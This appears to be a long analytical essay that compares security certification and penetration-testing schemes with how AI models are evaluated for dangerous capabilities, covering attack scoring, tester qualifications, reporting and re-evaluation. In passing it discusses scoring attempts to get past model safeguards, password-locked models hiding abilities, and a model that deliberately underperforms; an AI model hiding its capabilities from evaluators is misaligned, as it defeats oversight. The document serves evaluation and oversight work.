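Evaluators scoring a bypass already know that the model can give the forbidden answer, and the score measures how much work it takes to get it. They don't know in advance whether a model has a particular latent capability, which is one that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal. If they find it, attack potential measures how much effort it took to reach, and the model has the capability even if the total is high.

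The Common Criteria explicitly allow a certified product to have *residual vulnerabilities*, which are known weaknesses that only an attacker above the chosen grade could exploit in the product's current environment. At AVA_VAN.5, that attacker would have to be "beyond high".

Both conditions can change. Imagine that specialists from several fields spend six weeks and a €100,000 computer cluster fine-tuning a downloadable model until it can do something dangerous. Identification scores 15: 5 for time, 7 for expertise and 3 for equipment. If they publish only their recipe, a trained person with similar hardware might need three weeks to repeat it. That adds 12 points for a total of 27, which corresponds to resistance against Moderate attackers. If they publish the fine-tuned weights instead, a layman can run them on an ordinary workstation within a day. Exploitation drops to 5 and the total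 to 20, which is only Basic. The original model is the same in both cases. (Some of the effort may also have taught the model something new, so the score can't separate an ability that was hidden from one that the specialists created.)

If evaluators find no successful attack, they have nothing to score. They can't assign a high score, because they don't know what a successful attack would have required or whether one was possible. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, observes that evaluators typically don't recognise vulnerabilities that would take a very high attack potential to exploit. It therefore asks them to report residual vulnerabilities only one category above the level they tested. For example, an evaluator who tested for Basic attackers reports weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit, but the list may omit weaknesses that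 only a stronger attacker could exploit.

A negative result for a model should be limited in the same way. The evaluators could report that they looked for the ability with the time, skill, access and equipment of a Moderate attacker and didn't find it. An auditor can check most of those inputs, but nobody can infer from the report what a High attacker would have found.

### Disputes and partial results

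Evaluators must justify each value in their technical report, which lets the manufacturer challenge it before certification. The manufacturer, laboratory and certification body then discuss the score. If they can't agree, the certification body decides. The laboratory itself settles unclear cases of expertise. For example, it may rate an attacker who follows a published procedure as an expert if the procedure is very complex to carry out.

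A manufacturer usually argues that an attack is harder than the laboratory thinks, because a higher score helps its product pass. An AI developer has the same incentive when someone breaks its safeguards. If the developer also does the scoring, it can move a result across a threshold by calling a tester an "expert" instead of "proficient", which adds 3 identification points in the smartcard table. The table would be of little use to outsiders unless someone independent made the final decision.

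Laboratories may stop at a partial result if it clearly gives access to something the product should protect and the full attack is realistic, but they must account for the remaining work. Suppose an experiment reveals 88 bits of a 128-bit key. A machine that makes a billion guesses a second would find the other 40 in at most about 18 minutes, so the result supports a score for the full attack. If the experiment reveals only 48 bits, the same machine could need tens of millions of years, so the result supports that score only if the evaluators can show another way to get the remaining bits.

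When evaluators test a *sample with known secrets*, they already have the key, so they can check the bits they recover, stop early and estimate how long the rest would take. They may also estimate the exploitation points instead of attacking a second card, if they explain their reasoning. But according to Common Criteria, sometimes the only way to prove that an attack is realistic is to carry it out in full.

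Extrapolation works for keys because the effort needed to guess one more bit is known. AI evaluators rarely have a comparable figure. A model that completes 25 steps of the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack may be close to finishing, or it may be unable to do the next step. AI evaluators could follow the smartcard rule by testing the missing steps separately, giving the model some help, before estimating a score for the whole attack.

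### OSSTMM's single security score

ISECOM's OSSTMM also gives a numerical score, called the *rav*, but to the target instead of an attack. The analyst starts by counting the visible targets, points of access and unauthenticated connections between targets, and the total is called *porosity*. In a building, each door or window that opens is a point of access.

Next, the analyst counts *controls* of ten kinds, including authentication, confidentiality, alarms and indemnification (ways of making someone pay for a loss). Each control closes a tenth of a pore, so one control of each kind closes the pore completely. Finally, the analyst deducts for *limitations*, such as vulnerabilities in the target or faults in its controls. The deduction for a vulnerability is larger when more controls are missing.

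A rav of 100, which ISECOM calls "perfect security", means that the controls exactly balance the porosity and limitations. A lower score means there are too few controls, and a higher one means there are more than necessary. ISECOM considers a score of 95 for ten computers comparable to 95 for a thousand computers or for a building, since each has a 5 per cent shortfall in protection.

If the analyst finds no limitations, the score is

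rav = 100 + *F* − *P* − *FP*/100,

where *P* = [log₁₀(1 + 100*N*)]², *F* = [log₁₀(1 + 10*C*)]², *N* is the porosity and *C* is the number of controls. A visible server with one open port has a porosity of 2. If it requires a login, it has one control, and its rav is 95.7. If the owner then insures the server against theft, the insurance counts as indemnification and the rav rises to 96.4. Encrypting the connection instead would have raised it by exactly the same amount.

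Albrecht and Jensen object to this kind of addition because a log file and a login requirement protect against different threats and so have no common unit. In the manual, ISECOM defends the score by saying that it has no weights to skew it and that analysts count only what they can observe. Albrecht and Jensen reply that giving every control a tenth of a pore is also a choice of weights, and nothing in the manual shows that a log file closes as much of a pore as a login. They add that counting only what analysts can observe makes the count easier but doesn't make it a measure of security.

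They also criticise the rav for ignoring threats. It doesn't model an attacker, so it can't show whether a control is worth having. An engineer who wants to improve a poor score has to go back to the original findings, and "telnet is open" (telnet is an old, unencrypted way to log in remotely) contains more information than the number calculated from it.

Their worked example is less convincing. For a server much like the one above, they calculate a rav of about −12. They get that figure by using natural logarithms, although ISECOM specifies base 10, and by deducting a large amount for limitations that their description of the server doesn't mention. However, their main argument doesn't depend on the example, and a correct calculation has the same problem with insurance and encryption.

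A worse fault for anyone judging a clean report is that poor testing raises the rav. If the server has one vulnerability, a tester who finds it reports a score of about 87, while one who misses it reports 95.7. ISECOM accepts that unskilled analysts produce bad ravs and that no metric is immune to fudging. It recommends repeated tests over time, but these don't help a buyer who has only one report.

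### When a number helps

Some of the same criticism applies to attack potential. A month of work and an expert's skill have no common unit either, and Albrecht and Jensen advise security professionals to stop converting qualitative judgements into numbers. Common Criteria states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) already gives laboratories a separate interpretation for products such as tachographs.

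The smartcard table also fits software badly. O'Donoghue (2026) chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, he explains that people use the table where it was never meant to apply because there are few established alternatives. The table concentrates on physical attacks, while connected devices mostly face remote ones. The number of samples hardly matters in a remote attack, and manufacturers can often patch connected devices, unlike cards. Hosted AI models resemble connected devices in all these respects.

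One attack on the protected area of a phone's chip combined four vulnerabilities, each worth 6 to 8 points for identification. Under ENISA's rules, evaluators score the whole attack path once and normally count only the highest level of expertise and equipment. Finding all four flaws would take longer than finding one, but that adds only a few points. The full chain would therefore score little more than its hardest step, well below the 24 to 32 points that the four separate scores add up to. Bypassing a model's safeguards can also take several steps, such as getting past an input filter, then the refusal training, then an output filter. Under the same scoring table, a developer would get little credit for the extra layers.

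The top levels are also crude. Two experts from different fields score the same as ten, while ten from one field may count as a single expert. This would make it hard to distinguish the team of ten professionals in the EU Code's theft scenario from a much smaller team. Other rules are too precise. For a card with 20,000 copies, ENISA's formula rates an attack as impractical to identify if it needs 1,025 samples or more, but nobody can know so exactly how many cards a criminal could collect.

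Despite these faults, attack potential is much more useful than the rav. Each score belongs to a particular attack, so another laboratory can repeat the attack and dispute the points. The total is used only to judge whether a specified attacker could carry out the attack, and evaluators may depart from the table if they justify it. A one-point difference means little in itself, but the difference between 24 and 25 changes a card's rating, so the certification body should examine the reasons for those scores most closely.

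For the same reason, evaluators should publish the level they chose for each factor along with the total. In the general table, the attack on the card's key scored 15, and so would an attack that took an amateur five months with standard equipment. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic in rating how long an attack takes. If an agent did the amateur's five months of work in a day, that attack's score would drop to zero. The key attack would lose at most 2 points for time, and the attacker would still need the oscilloscope and the confidential documents. A buyer who saw only the two scores of 15 could not tell which product to replace.

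## Who is qualified to test, and how much testers differ

A laboratory can score an expert's attack only if someone on its staff is skilled enough to find it. Otherwise, the laboratory may miss the attack and pass the product. Most security schemes therefore have rules on who may test, and AI guidelines have begun to include similar rules.

### Requirements for bank testers

The TLPT regulation has unusually exact rules about who can test. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Together they must have worked on at least five earlier assignments. The testing firm must give the bank detailed CVs, copies of suitable certificates and five references, and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The team also needs skills beyond hacking, including physical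 break-ins, deceiving staff, risk management and knowledge of the bank's business.

The bank's control team checks candidates against these requirements, records its assessment and sends the evidence to the authority's test managers before signing a contract. If the authority considers the testers unqualified, the bank can't hire them. The European Commission allows exceptions, such as when no qualified firm is available. The bank must then reduce the extra risk and record how it did so, and the authority reviews the case.

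An auditor can check almost all of these qualifications from documents, but documents are only indirect evidence of skill. A tester's two years of experience could consist of running the same scanner, and a firm will offer its happiest clients as references.

### Certificates and accreditation

The regulation doesn't name any certificates, so banks rely on those the industry recognises. CREST, a non-profit industry body, examines individual testers and accredits the companies that employ them. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre's CHECK scheme approves companies to test government systems under a qualified team leader. ISECOM certifies individuals in its own method, OSSTMM. Candidates for the well-known Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) certificate have about a day to break into a set of machines.

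A company may keep its accreditation after its best tester leaves. A personal certificate stays with the tester, but it isn't evidence that the employer will store a client's data safely. The US Department of Defense accredits each red team as a unit, which is closer to what a client gets.

An accreditation body assesses Common Criteria laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and the certification scheme then licenses them to evaluate products. ISO/IEC 17025 also calls for laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible. They often do this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their results. Like the OSCP exam, proficiency testing measures ability rather than years of experience.

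### The EU Code's qualifications, line by line

Appendix 3 of the EU Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. A team testing whether a model can help with biological weapons would need to understand both biology and language models.

| Requirement | TLPT: external testers | EU Code: model evaluators |
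|---|---|---|
| Experience | Manager with five years; two others with two years each | Three years in a relevant field, or the equivalent if the field is new (indicative) |
| Academic work | None required | A PhD, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience (indicative) |
| Past work | Five assignments across the team; five references | Having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used (indicative) |
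| Certificates | Copies of suitable ones | None mentioned |
| Team size | At least three | "Adequate staffing" |
| Insurance | Professional indemnity | None mentioned |
| Conflicts of interest | Separation from certain intelligence and defensive work | External evaluators must be independent; no list of conflicting work |
| Check before hiring | The bank, then the authority | The developer |
| Exceptions | Recorded, with measures to reduce the risk | No record needed, since the list is only indicative |

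The indicative qualifications are alternatives, so someone with a new PhD and no experience of testing models could satisfy the list. That person might be excellent at recognising a correct virology protocol but poor at getting a model to produce one. External evaluators must also be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations", but the appendix doesn't specify how many evaluations or years of experience they need.

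Strict requirements would be hard to write for such a young field. In 2026, few people had five years' experience eliciting capabilities from language models, and some of what they learned on older models may no longer apply. But the TLPT regulation shows that a strict rule can still allow for unusual cases. If the Code's list were binding and developers had to record exceptions, an auditor would at least see which evaluators fell short and why the developer hired them.

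### Accreditation for AI evaluators in 2026

No scheme appears to have been accrediting evaluators for skill at elicitation in late 2026. The nearest programmes are IEEE's CertifAIEd and one run by the German testing company TÜV SÜD. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), they certify individuals in managing AI systems and assuring their quality.

The Dubai International Financial Centre introduced an accreditation and certification framework in 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the most explicit arrangement for third-party certification in its sample. The framework uses the data protection commissioner's existing power to accredit certification bodies, so it grew out of privacy law rather than testing for dangerous capabilities.

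*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares national systems on six criteria for independent verification, none of which is about whether evaluators can bring out a model's abilities. One criterion is whether the national accreditation body covers certification of AI management systems, the procedures by which a company runs its AI work.

### Ten professionals on the same network

All these rules are based on the assumption that qualified testers will produce broadly similar results. Researchers rarely check this because they have to give several people the same target, which is expensive.

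In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each tester received the same kind of virtual machine, a student-level account and the same instructions, and had about ten hours of active work within four days. The researchers checked every reported vulnerability and scored it by severity and technical difficulty.

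The ten testers made 69 valid reports covering 49 different vulnerabilities. Individual testers found between 3 and 13, so even the two who found the most each reported only about a quarter of the 49. Most testers found the same two vulnerabilities, but their findings otherwise overlapped little. Based on these counts, at least 37 of the 49 vulnerabilities must have been found by only one tester.

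Those single finds suggest that plenty remained to be found. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the share of finds made only once as the probability that the next find will be new. Here that share is at least 37 out of 69, so a valid report from an eleventh tester would probably have described something the first ten missed.

A longer test would probably have produced more overlap, since penetration tests usually last one or two weeks and nobody could examine 8,000 machines closely in ten hours. The top scorer had also studied the network from outside before receiving the virtual machine. All ten testers still found at least one critical vulnerability, so a client who hired any one of them would have received an alarming report and might reasonably have thought it complete.

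### Whether credentials predicted success

Certificates didn't predict scores well. Four of the testers who held the OSCP certificate scored 68.4, 65.0, 26.4 and 25.4. The last two were the lowest scores in the group, and the highest was 111.4. Time spent testing didn't correlate with success either, partly because some testers left scans running and came back for the results.

Past discoveries predicted scores somewhat better. The four highest scorers had all previously found serious vulnerabilities in software with at least 10,000 users. However, the owner of a penetration testing firm had done so too and came seventh, and a tester who had found a critical vulnerability in a less widely used program came ninth. This evidence is only suggestive, because Lin and colleagues had too few participants for reliable statistical tests.

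Code review shows a similar pattern. Researchers hired 30 web developers to examine the same small application, and none found all seven of its known vulnerabilities. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so counting reports would have been a bad way to choose the best reviewer.

Beginners can also find many vulnerabilities collectively. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021) describes student teams that independently tested the same application. Most students had little or no security experience before the course, but together they recorded over 450 vulnerabilities, of which 191 remained after duplicates and false reports were removed.

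Practitioners nevertheless consider experience very important. Penetration testers interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) attributed their intuition to earlier tests, hacking competitions, previous work for the same client and work as software developers. Practice may well have made each of them better, but that doesn't show that a tester with five years' experience is better than another with two, which is the comparison a hiring rule depends on.

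### Relying on one team

Some differences between testers come from their methods. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams compared four methods on three electronic health record systems in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013). Two were manual. In *systematic* testing, the tester works through prepared test cases, and in *exploratory* testing, the tester invents tests along the way. The other two were automated attacks on the running program and automated analysis of its source code. No method found every type of vulnerability, and different tools found few of the same vulnerabilities.

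In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Automated source code analysis found the most vulnerabilities, but exploratory testing found more severe ones, and each method found some that the others missed. This supports Albrecht and Jensen's warning against fixing a test's steps in advance.

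These two studies compared methods, not people, so they can't show how much two teams using the same method would differ. But they suggest that a second team adds more if it works differently from the first. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021) cites a related study of hackers and software testers, in which Votipka and colleagues found that varied experience among the people searching improves the overall result.

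A team's detection rate, *d*, also helps estimate how much a second team adds. Suppose the chance that a serious flaw or dangerous ability exists is one half before testing, and *d* is 0.6. After one team's clean report, the chance that it exists is about 29 per cent. A second clean report reduces this to about 14 per cent if the teams' failures are independent. If both teams would miss the same things, the chance stays at about 29 per cent.

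Two elicitation teams that download the same scaffold and read the same papers are probably closer to the second case. Sinha and colleagues recommend combining AI and security specialists, and consulting chemists or virologists when the test concerns weapons. A developer could also give its scaffold to one team and have the other build one from scratch.

When teams get different scores on the same model, the developer should report the highest one it can reproduce. Averaging in a less skilled team's score would make the model look less capable than it is.

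### What would prove skill at elicitation

Credentials are the easiest evidence to collect, and they can show that an evaluator knows chemistry or can write software. Both matter, but none of the Code's three indicative qualifications requires an evaluator to have raised a model's score.

Past results are more relevant. A team could show that it got a much higher score from a model than an earlier team had. But confidentiality makes such records incomplete. One of the ten professionals had found many vulnerabilities for clients but could not disclose the details. Records also omit anything a team missed without anyone noticing.

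A certification body could use the smartcard levels of expertise to assess evaluators from logs of their earlier evaluations, with confidential details removed. ENISA expects an expert to invent or adapt attacks, but a proficient attacker only to adjust the settings of existing tools. In elicitation, a proficient evaluator might run a published scaffold with a larger token budget, while an expert would work out why the model was failing and build something to fix it.

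A practical test would give the strongest evidence of a tester's skill. METR's idea of trying an evaluation procedure on a password-locked model could also be used to test the people who run the procedure. An organiser would train several models to hide different abilities, record how well each performs when unlocked, and give the locked versions to candidate teams with a fixed budget. Each team's score would be the share of hidden abilities it recovered.

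The organiser should include some models that never had the ability, because a team that fine-tunes a model on too many worked examples may teach it the task instead of uncovering an ability it already had. If a team "recovers" the ability from a model that never had it, the team's other successes may be false too.

A short exam would not prove much. If a team recovers the hidden ability in all *n* models, the lowest detection rate consistent with that result, at the 95 per cent confidence level, is

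*d* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

With five models, this is only 55 per cent. To show a rate of at least 80 per cent, a team would need 14 successes out of 14, and for 90 per cent, 29 out of 29. Few organisations would build 29 models for one candidate, but an organisation could reuse a set for many candidates if it kept the hidden abilities secret.

The tasks also have to resemble real evaluations. Lin and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5, with five different scaffolds on the university network. It scored 53.2 with their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, 38.6 with OpenAI's Codex, and 19.4 with a simpler one called CyAgent. GPT-5 found nothing with the other two, because it refused the task in one and got stuck early in the other. Each configuration ran only once. The comparison is between pieces of software, but people design scaffolds, and their choices made a large difference here.

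On Cybench, a set of short hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. The two scaffolds would therefore have received about the same rating on an exam made of short challenges, although one scored nearly three times as much as the other on a real network.

Proficiency testing already has an institutional model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites the international standards for testing laboratories and for organisations that run proficiency tests. An AI version could send the same locked models to every accredited evaluator each year. Evaluators may try harder when they know they are being examined, so it would be better to slip an occasional locked model into their ordinary work. (A model that deliberately underperforms on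 its own initiative may be harder to unlock than one trained to do so for an exam.)

### Who chooses and pays the testers

A skilled team may still avoid upsetting the client who pays it. In Common Criteria evaluations, the manufacturer normally chooses and pays the laboratory. This gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient, although a separate certification body reviews its work.

Under the TLPT regulation, banks hire their own testers, but the authority can veto their choice. The firm that gathers intelligence on likely attackers must always come from outside the bank. One company can supply both the intelligence and the red team if it keeps the two groups of staff separate. Testers cannot work for an intelligence firm while it is helping to defend the same bank. The European Commission encourages authorities to keep test managers out of other supervision of the bank during the test.

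Some firms can use their own employees as testers if the authority approves. The internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the previous 12 months. The firm must have a written policy on their competence and conflicts of interest. It must also state in the project documents and both main test reports that the testers are internal. The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must always use external testers.

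A firm that uses internal testers must bring in an external team for every third test. With one test every three years, nine years could pass between external tests. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal, so a firm can't satisfy the rule by adding one consultant to its own team. The regulation doesn't require a different external team each time, although the low overlap among the ten professionals' findings suggests that a new team would find new problems.

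AI developers may release several models in one year, so rotating testers after a set number of models would suit them better than rotating after a set number of years. Internal evaluators usually know the model better and have more access to it, while external evaluators are less likely to share the developer's assumptions. A developer could use both for every major model and change the external team regularly.

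Self-assessment is still the norm in AI regulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some do both. Government evaluators such as AISI don't depend on fees from developers, but AISI has no regulatory powers, so it needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

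The EU Code goes further than most by requiring independent external evaluation in addition to the developer's own. It also bars developers from storing or analysing the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, since a developer could otherwise patch its model for those particular questions. But the developer appoints the evaluators and may accept their word that they have enough staff. The three conditions evaluators must meet cover expertise, information security and confidentiality, but not payment or other business with the developer.

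The Code lets a developer skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. The second is when the developer fails to find qualified evaluators after an early search, for which the Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it may release the model without an external test, whereas a bank that can't find fully qualified testers still has to run the test with less qualified ones and manage the risk.

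## Reports, retained evidence and sign-off

Outsiders can judge a penetration test only from the report and evidence the testers leave behind. The PTES FAQ says that a standard for testing would be useless without one for the report.

### What the client receives

PTES's *Reporting* divides the report into an executive summary, for the managers who oversee security, and a technical report. The summary covers the purpose of the test, the overall risk, the main findings and a prioritised plan for fixing them. If the objectives changed during the test, the testers list every change in the summary and attach the letter of amendment.

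Under PTES, the technical report names the people involved on both sides and states the scope and "strength of test". It includes a timeline of the attacks and lists both the machines that testers broke into and those they failed to exploit. From these lists, a client can see, for example, that testers attacked forty machines and got into three, which shows much more about their effort than the three successes alone. But PTES gives no unit for the strength of a test, so a tester can simply write "moderate". The client is normally the only outside reader. PTES also recommends ending the report on a positive note.

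ISECOM requires a nine-page form, the Security Test Audit Report, to accompany the full report. The analyst enters the date, duration and type of test, then marks each task on a list as completed, unfinished or not applicable. ISECOM will still recognise an incomplete test if she ran out of time or the client refused part of it, as long as the form shows what she left out and why. She signs a statement that she has personally verified everything in the report. With the client's permission, she can send the form to ISECOM, where an auditor verifies, signs and stamps it.

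A form like this would show at once that an AI team had never tried fine-tuning. It would be less useful for judging how hard the team worked on the methods it did try. One of ISECOM's tasks is to search for new ways around the target's access points, and an analyst could mark that complete after an hour or a month.

### What the authority receives

Under the TLPT regulation, the bank's defenders (the "blue team") write a report too. Suppose the testers finish their attack on 1 June.

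| Deadline | Who | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June (4 weeks) | Testers | Flags reached and missed, methods that worked and failed, deviations from the plan, leg-ups |
| 10 August (10 weeks) | Defenders | For each step the testers described, what the defenders detected, with log entries |
| 10 August (10 weeks) | Both | A joint replay of the attack and defence |
| 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete | Bank | A summary of the findings and a remediation plan |

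The defenders' report gives the authority a second record of the same events. If the testers report sending 300 forged emails in April, the bank's mail server should have a record of them. This check is limited because good testers hide their work and the defenders can list only what they detected. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent might be usage records from the servers that ran the model, which would show any runs the evaluators left out of their own log.

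For every finding, the remediation plan gives the root cause, the proposed fix, its expected completion date and the staff responsible. The authority approves the summary report and issues a much shorter attestation. The attestation gives the dates of the test, the number of days of active attack, the functions in scope and any of these that the testers did not test. The European Commission also requires the authority to list the documents it examined, so that someone who sees only the attestation knows what evidence the authority relied on.

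### A certifier who can refuse

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the laboratory writes a technical report with its findings, verdicts and reasons. *Evaluation and Certification* (2023), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, defines certification as oversight of the evaluation process.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for EUCC, the European version of the scheme. A manufacturer can't certify its own product. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the laboratory's report is consistent with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly.

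The laboratory and the certification body keep all their documents for at least five years after the certificate is withdrawn. The manufacturer keeps its records and a specimen of the product for the same period, so an investigator could later repeat an attack on the version the laboratory tested. An AI developer could do the same by archiving the tested model with its scaffold and tools. Without that copy, nobody could rerun a disputed test after the developer retired the model.

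National authorities must also sample at least 4 per cent of certificates each year, chosen according to risk. If they chose at random, a certificate valid for five years would have about an 18 per cent chance of being sampled at least once.

All four schemes produce a record that lets someone other than the tester judge the testing effort, but they differ in what that person can do about a poor test.

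| Scheme | Main evidence of effort | Who judges it | What they can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTES | Timeline, strength of test, failed attacks | The client | Whatever the contract allows |
| OSSTMM | Duration, status of each task, signature | The client, and ISECOM if the client agrees | ISECOM's certification |
| TLPT | Approved plan, weekly updates, reports from testers and defenders | A public authority | The attestation |
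| EUCC | Technical report and supporting evidence | A certification body | The certificate |

### What AI developers report

AI developers usually publish their test results in a model report, also called a system card. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how these reports describe chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Outsiders can also use the standard to score a report.

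Its checklist has three items on elicitation. The report should:

- specify the exact versions of the model that the evaluators tested
- specify which safeguards were active and how the evaluators adapted their elicitation
- describe the elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail"

The first two items cover facts that an auditor could confirm from the test logs. They also help a reader interpret a low score. Some developers have reported results only for models with safeguards already applied. Such a model may score badly because it refused to answer, because the evaluators elicited it poorly or because it lacks the ability.

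The item on techniques is harder to apply because reviewers may disagree about how much detail is enough, and the checklist has no unit of effort. Some of its other items would help, such as the number of runs and the results under alternative conditions. For instance, if a developer reports scores with and without a search tool, readers can see how much the tool mattered.

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests themselves. A developer that spent one afternoon on prompting could therefore get full marks for describing that work accurately. That would still be an improvement, because readers would know to give the result little weight.

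Under METR's guidelines, evaluators also sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. This declaration covers only what they know, whereas ISECOM's analyst signs for facts that someone can compare with her records. It is more useful if the evaluators also describe everything they tried.

### What an auditor can learn from published figures

Google DeepMind tested machine-learning research in two set-ups, and its figures for them were among the most exact any developer had published by November 2025. An auditor with only these figures could answer some questions about effort but not others.

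| Question | Answer from the figures |
|---|---|
| How many runs were there, and how long was each? | 43 of 45 minutes; 16 of two hours |
| How much running time did each set-up get? | About 32 hours |
| If every run had failed, how high could the true success rate still be? | About 7 per cent for 43 runs; about 17 per cent for 16 |
| How many tokens did the model use? | Unknown |
| How many people worked on the scaffold, and for how long? | Unknown |
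| Which prompts and tools did they try and discard? | Unknown |
| Would longer runs have produced better results? | Unknown |
| Did anyone outside the company check the logs? | Unknown |

The percentages are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence, assuming independent runs that either succeed or fail. The auditor can work out a good deal about the final measurement but almost nothing about the work that came before it, which is most of elicitation. Thirty-two hours with a scaffold that three engineers spent a month improving would be a far stronger test than the same time with the first scaffold that ran without crashing.

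More recent system cards have related gaps. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues examined cards from some of the largest developers and found very limited information on why the developers chose the benchmarks they reported, whether they had tried others, and whether test questions overlapped with the training data. Readers therefore can't rule out that a developer left out a test because it disliked the result.

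### Writing down the plan first

*PREP-Eval* is a protocol for evaluating any kind of AI system. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, which they register before running the tests. If they change the plan later, they document and justify each change. Two of the ten authors work at the EU's AI Office, but the protocol has no legal force. Carro and colleagues suggest that it could sometimes serve as the requirements in an evaluation contract.

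The idea of registration comes partly from medicine. Drug companies had an incentive to hide evidence that a drug didn't work or had side effects, and most countries now require them to register their methods and get a regulator's approval before a clinical trial.

Developers may be similarly tempted to stop elicitation early. Suppose a developer must add expensive precautions if its model solves half of a set of dangerous tasks. After ten days of work, the model solves 46 per cent. Another ten days might bring the model to the threshold, so the developer has an incentive to stop. If it had registered a plan for 20 days, it would have to explain why it stopped early.

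Registering a plan doesn't make it adequate, since a team that registers a two-day test only has to do two days' work. The TLPT regulation deals with this by requiring the authority to approve the testers' plan before they attack. Elicitation is also hard to plan in detail, because evaluators have to respond to failures that appear only during testing. They could register the tasks, budget and stopping rule, and choose prompts and tools as they go.

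### Tests bought to satisfy a rule

Penetration tests can be poor even under a detailed reporting rule if the buyer wants only the paperwork. Security testers have complained about this for years, particularly about tests done for the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to organisations that handle card data.

According to CyberSecPlus' *PCI-DSS V4 pen testing*, version 4.0 of PCI DSS requires a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to the systems that handle card data. Qualified people must do the test, using a documented method based on an accepted approach such as NIST's guide or PTES. Neither NIST's guide nor PTES sets a minimum amount of testing, so a merchant can follow either and still buy a very small test.

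Netragard, a testing company, argues that merchants do this. PCI DSS doesn't define how capable an attacker the testers must imitate, so the cheapest and most basic service will satisfy it. Netragard compares this to testing a bulletproof vest with a squirt gun, and adds that sellers compete on price instead of the quality of their teams. Netragard would gain if customers bought more demanding tests, but others share its concern. ISACA's *The Validity of Penetration Tests* contends that compliance and market pressure make test results less valid, and eWEEK's *Security Experts* describes merchants as "racing to the bottom" for their certificates. These are practitioners' judgements rather than measurements, though they fit the incentives.

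Bob Russo, general manager of the council that maintains the standard, told eWEEK that he knew of no merchant breached in the previous four or five years that had been compliant at the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investigators know where to look after a break-in and will often find some rule that the merchant had broken. Few breached merchants may therefore be found compliant, even if the tests are poor.

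A better defence is that a weak minimum is better than none. Fortune (2015) described compliance as the bottom rung of a ladder towards security and reported that more companies were complying. A shop that would never have paid for a test now has to, and even a cheap tester may notice a default password on the shop's website. Netragard rejects this argument, saying that a test below realistic threat levels won't keep attackers out and may give the customer a false sense of security.

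A weak test is better than none only if its report shows how weak it was. A clean report from weak testers leaves the client slightly better informed, but a client who mistakes them for strong testers will think the system much safer than it is and may cancel other precautions.

The defence works less well for AI. A cheap penetration test can still give the merchant a list of flaws to fix, but a cheap capability test mostly produces a finding that the model is not dangerous, which the developer may then use to justify a release. Merchants also have some reason to want a thorough test, since a break-in would cost them money, whereas an AI developer may have to delay its product if it finds a dangerous capability.

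### How long a result lasts

An EUCC certificate is valid for up to five years, or longer if the national authority agrees. Two kinds of event can require new work before the certificate expires.

The first is a change to the product. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a *major* change as one that may weaken the assurance expressed in the certificate, and a *minor* change as one that doesn't. A major change requires a re-evaluation, although the laboratory can reuse any earlier results that still apply. A minor change needs only a maintenance report. The manufacturer analyses the effect of the change, but the certification body decides whether it is major or minor.

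Several minor changes can together count as a major one. This rule would be valuable for AI models, which developers may update many times a year. If each of ten updates raised a model's success rate on dangerous tasks by two percentage points, the developer could call each update minor, even though the total rose by 20 points. The EU Code of Practice lets a developer skip external evaluation for a model similar to one already assessed, so small changes could add up in the same way there unless someone compares each new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

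A product can also need *reassessment* when it hasn't changed but the threats have. The same laboratory usually reruns the parts of the evaluation that the new threats affect, especially the vulnerability analysis. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope.

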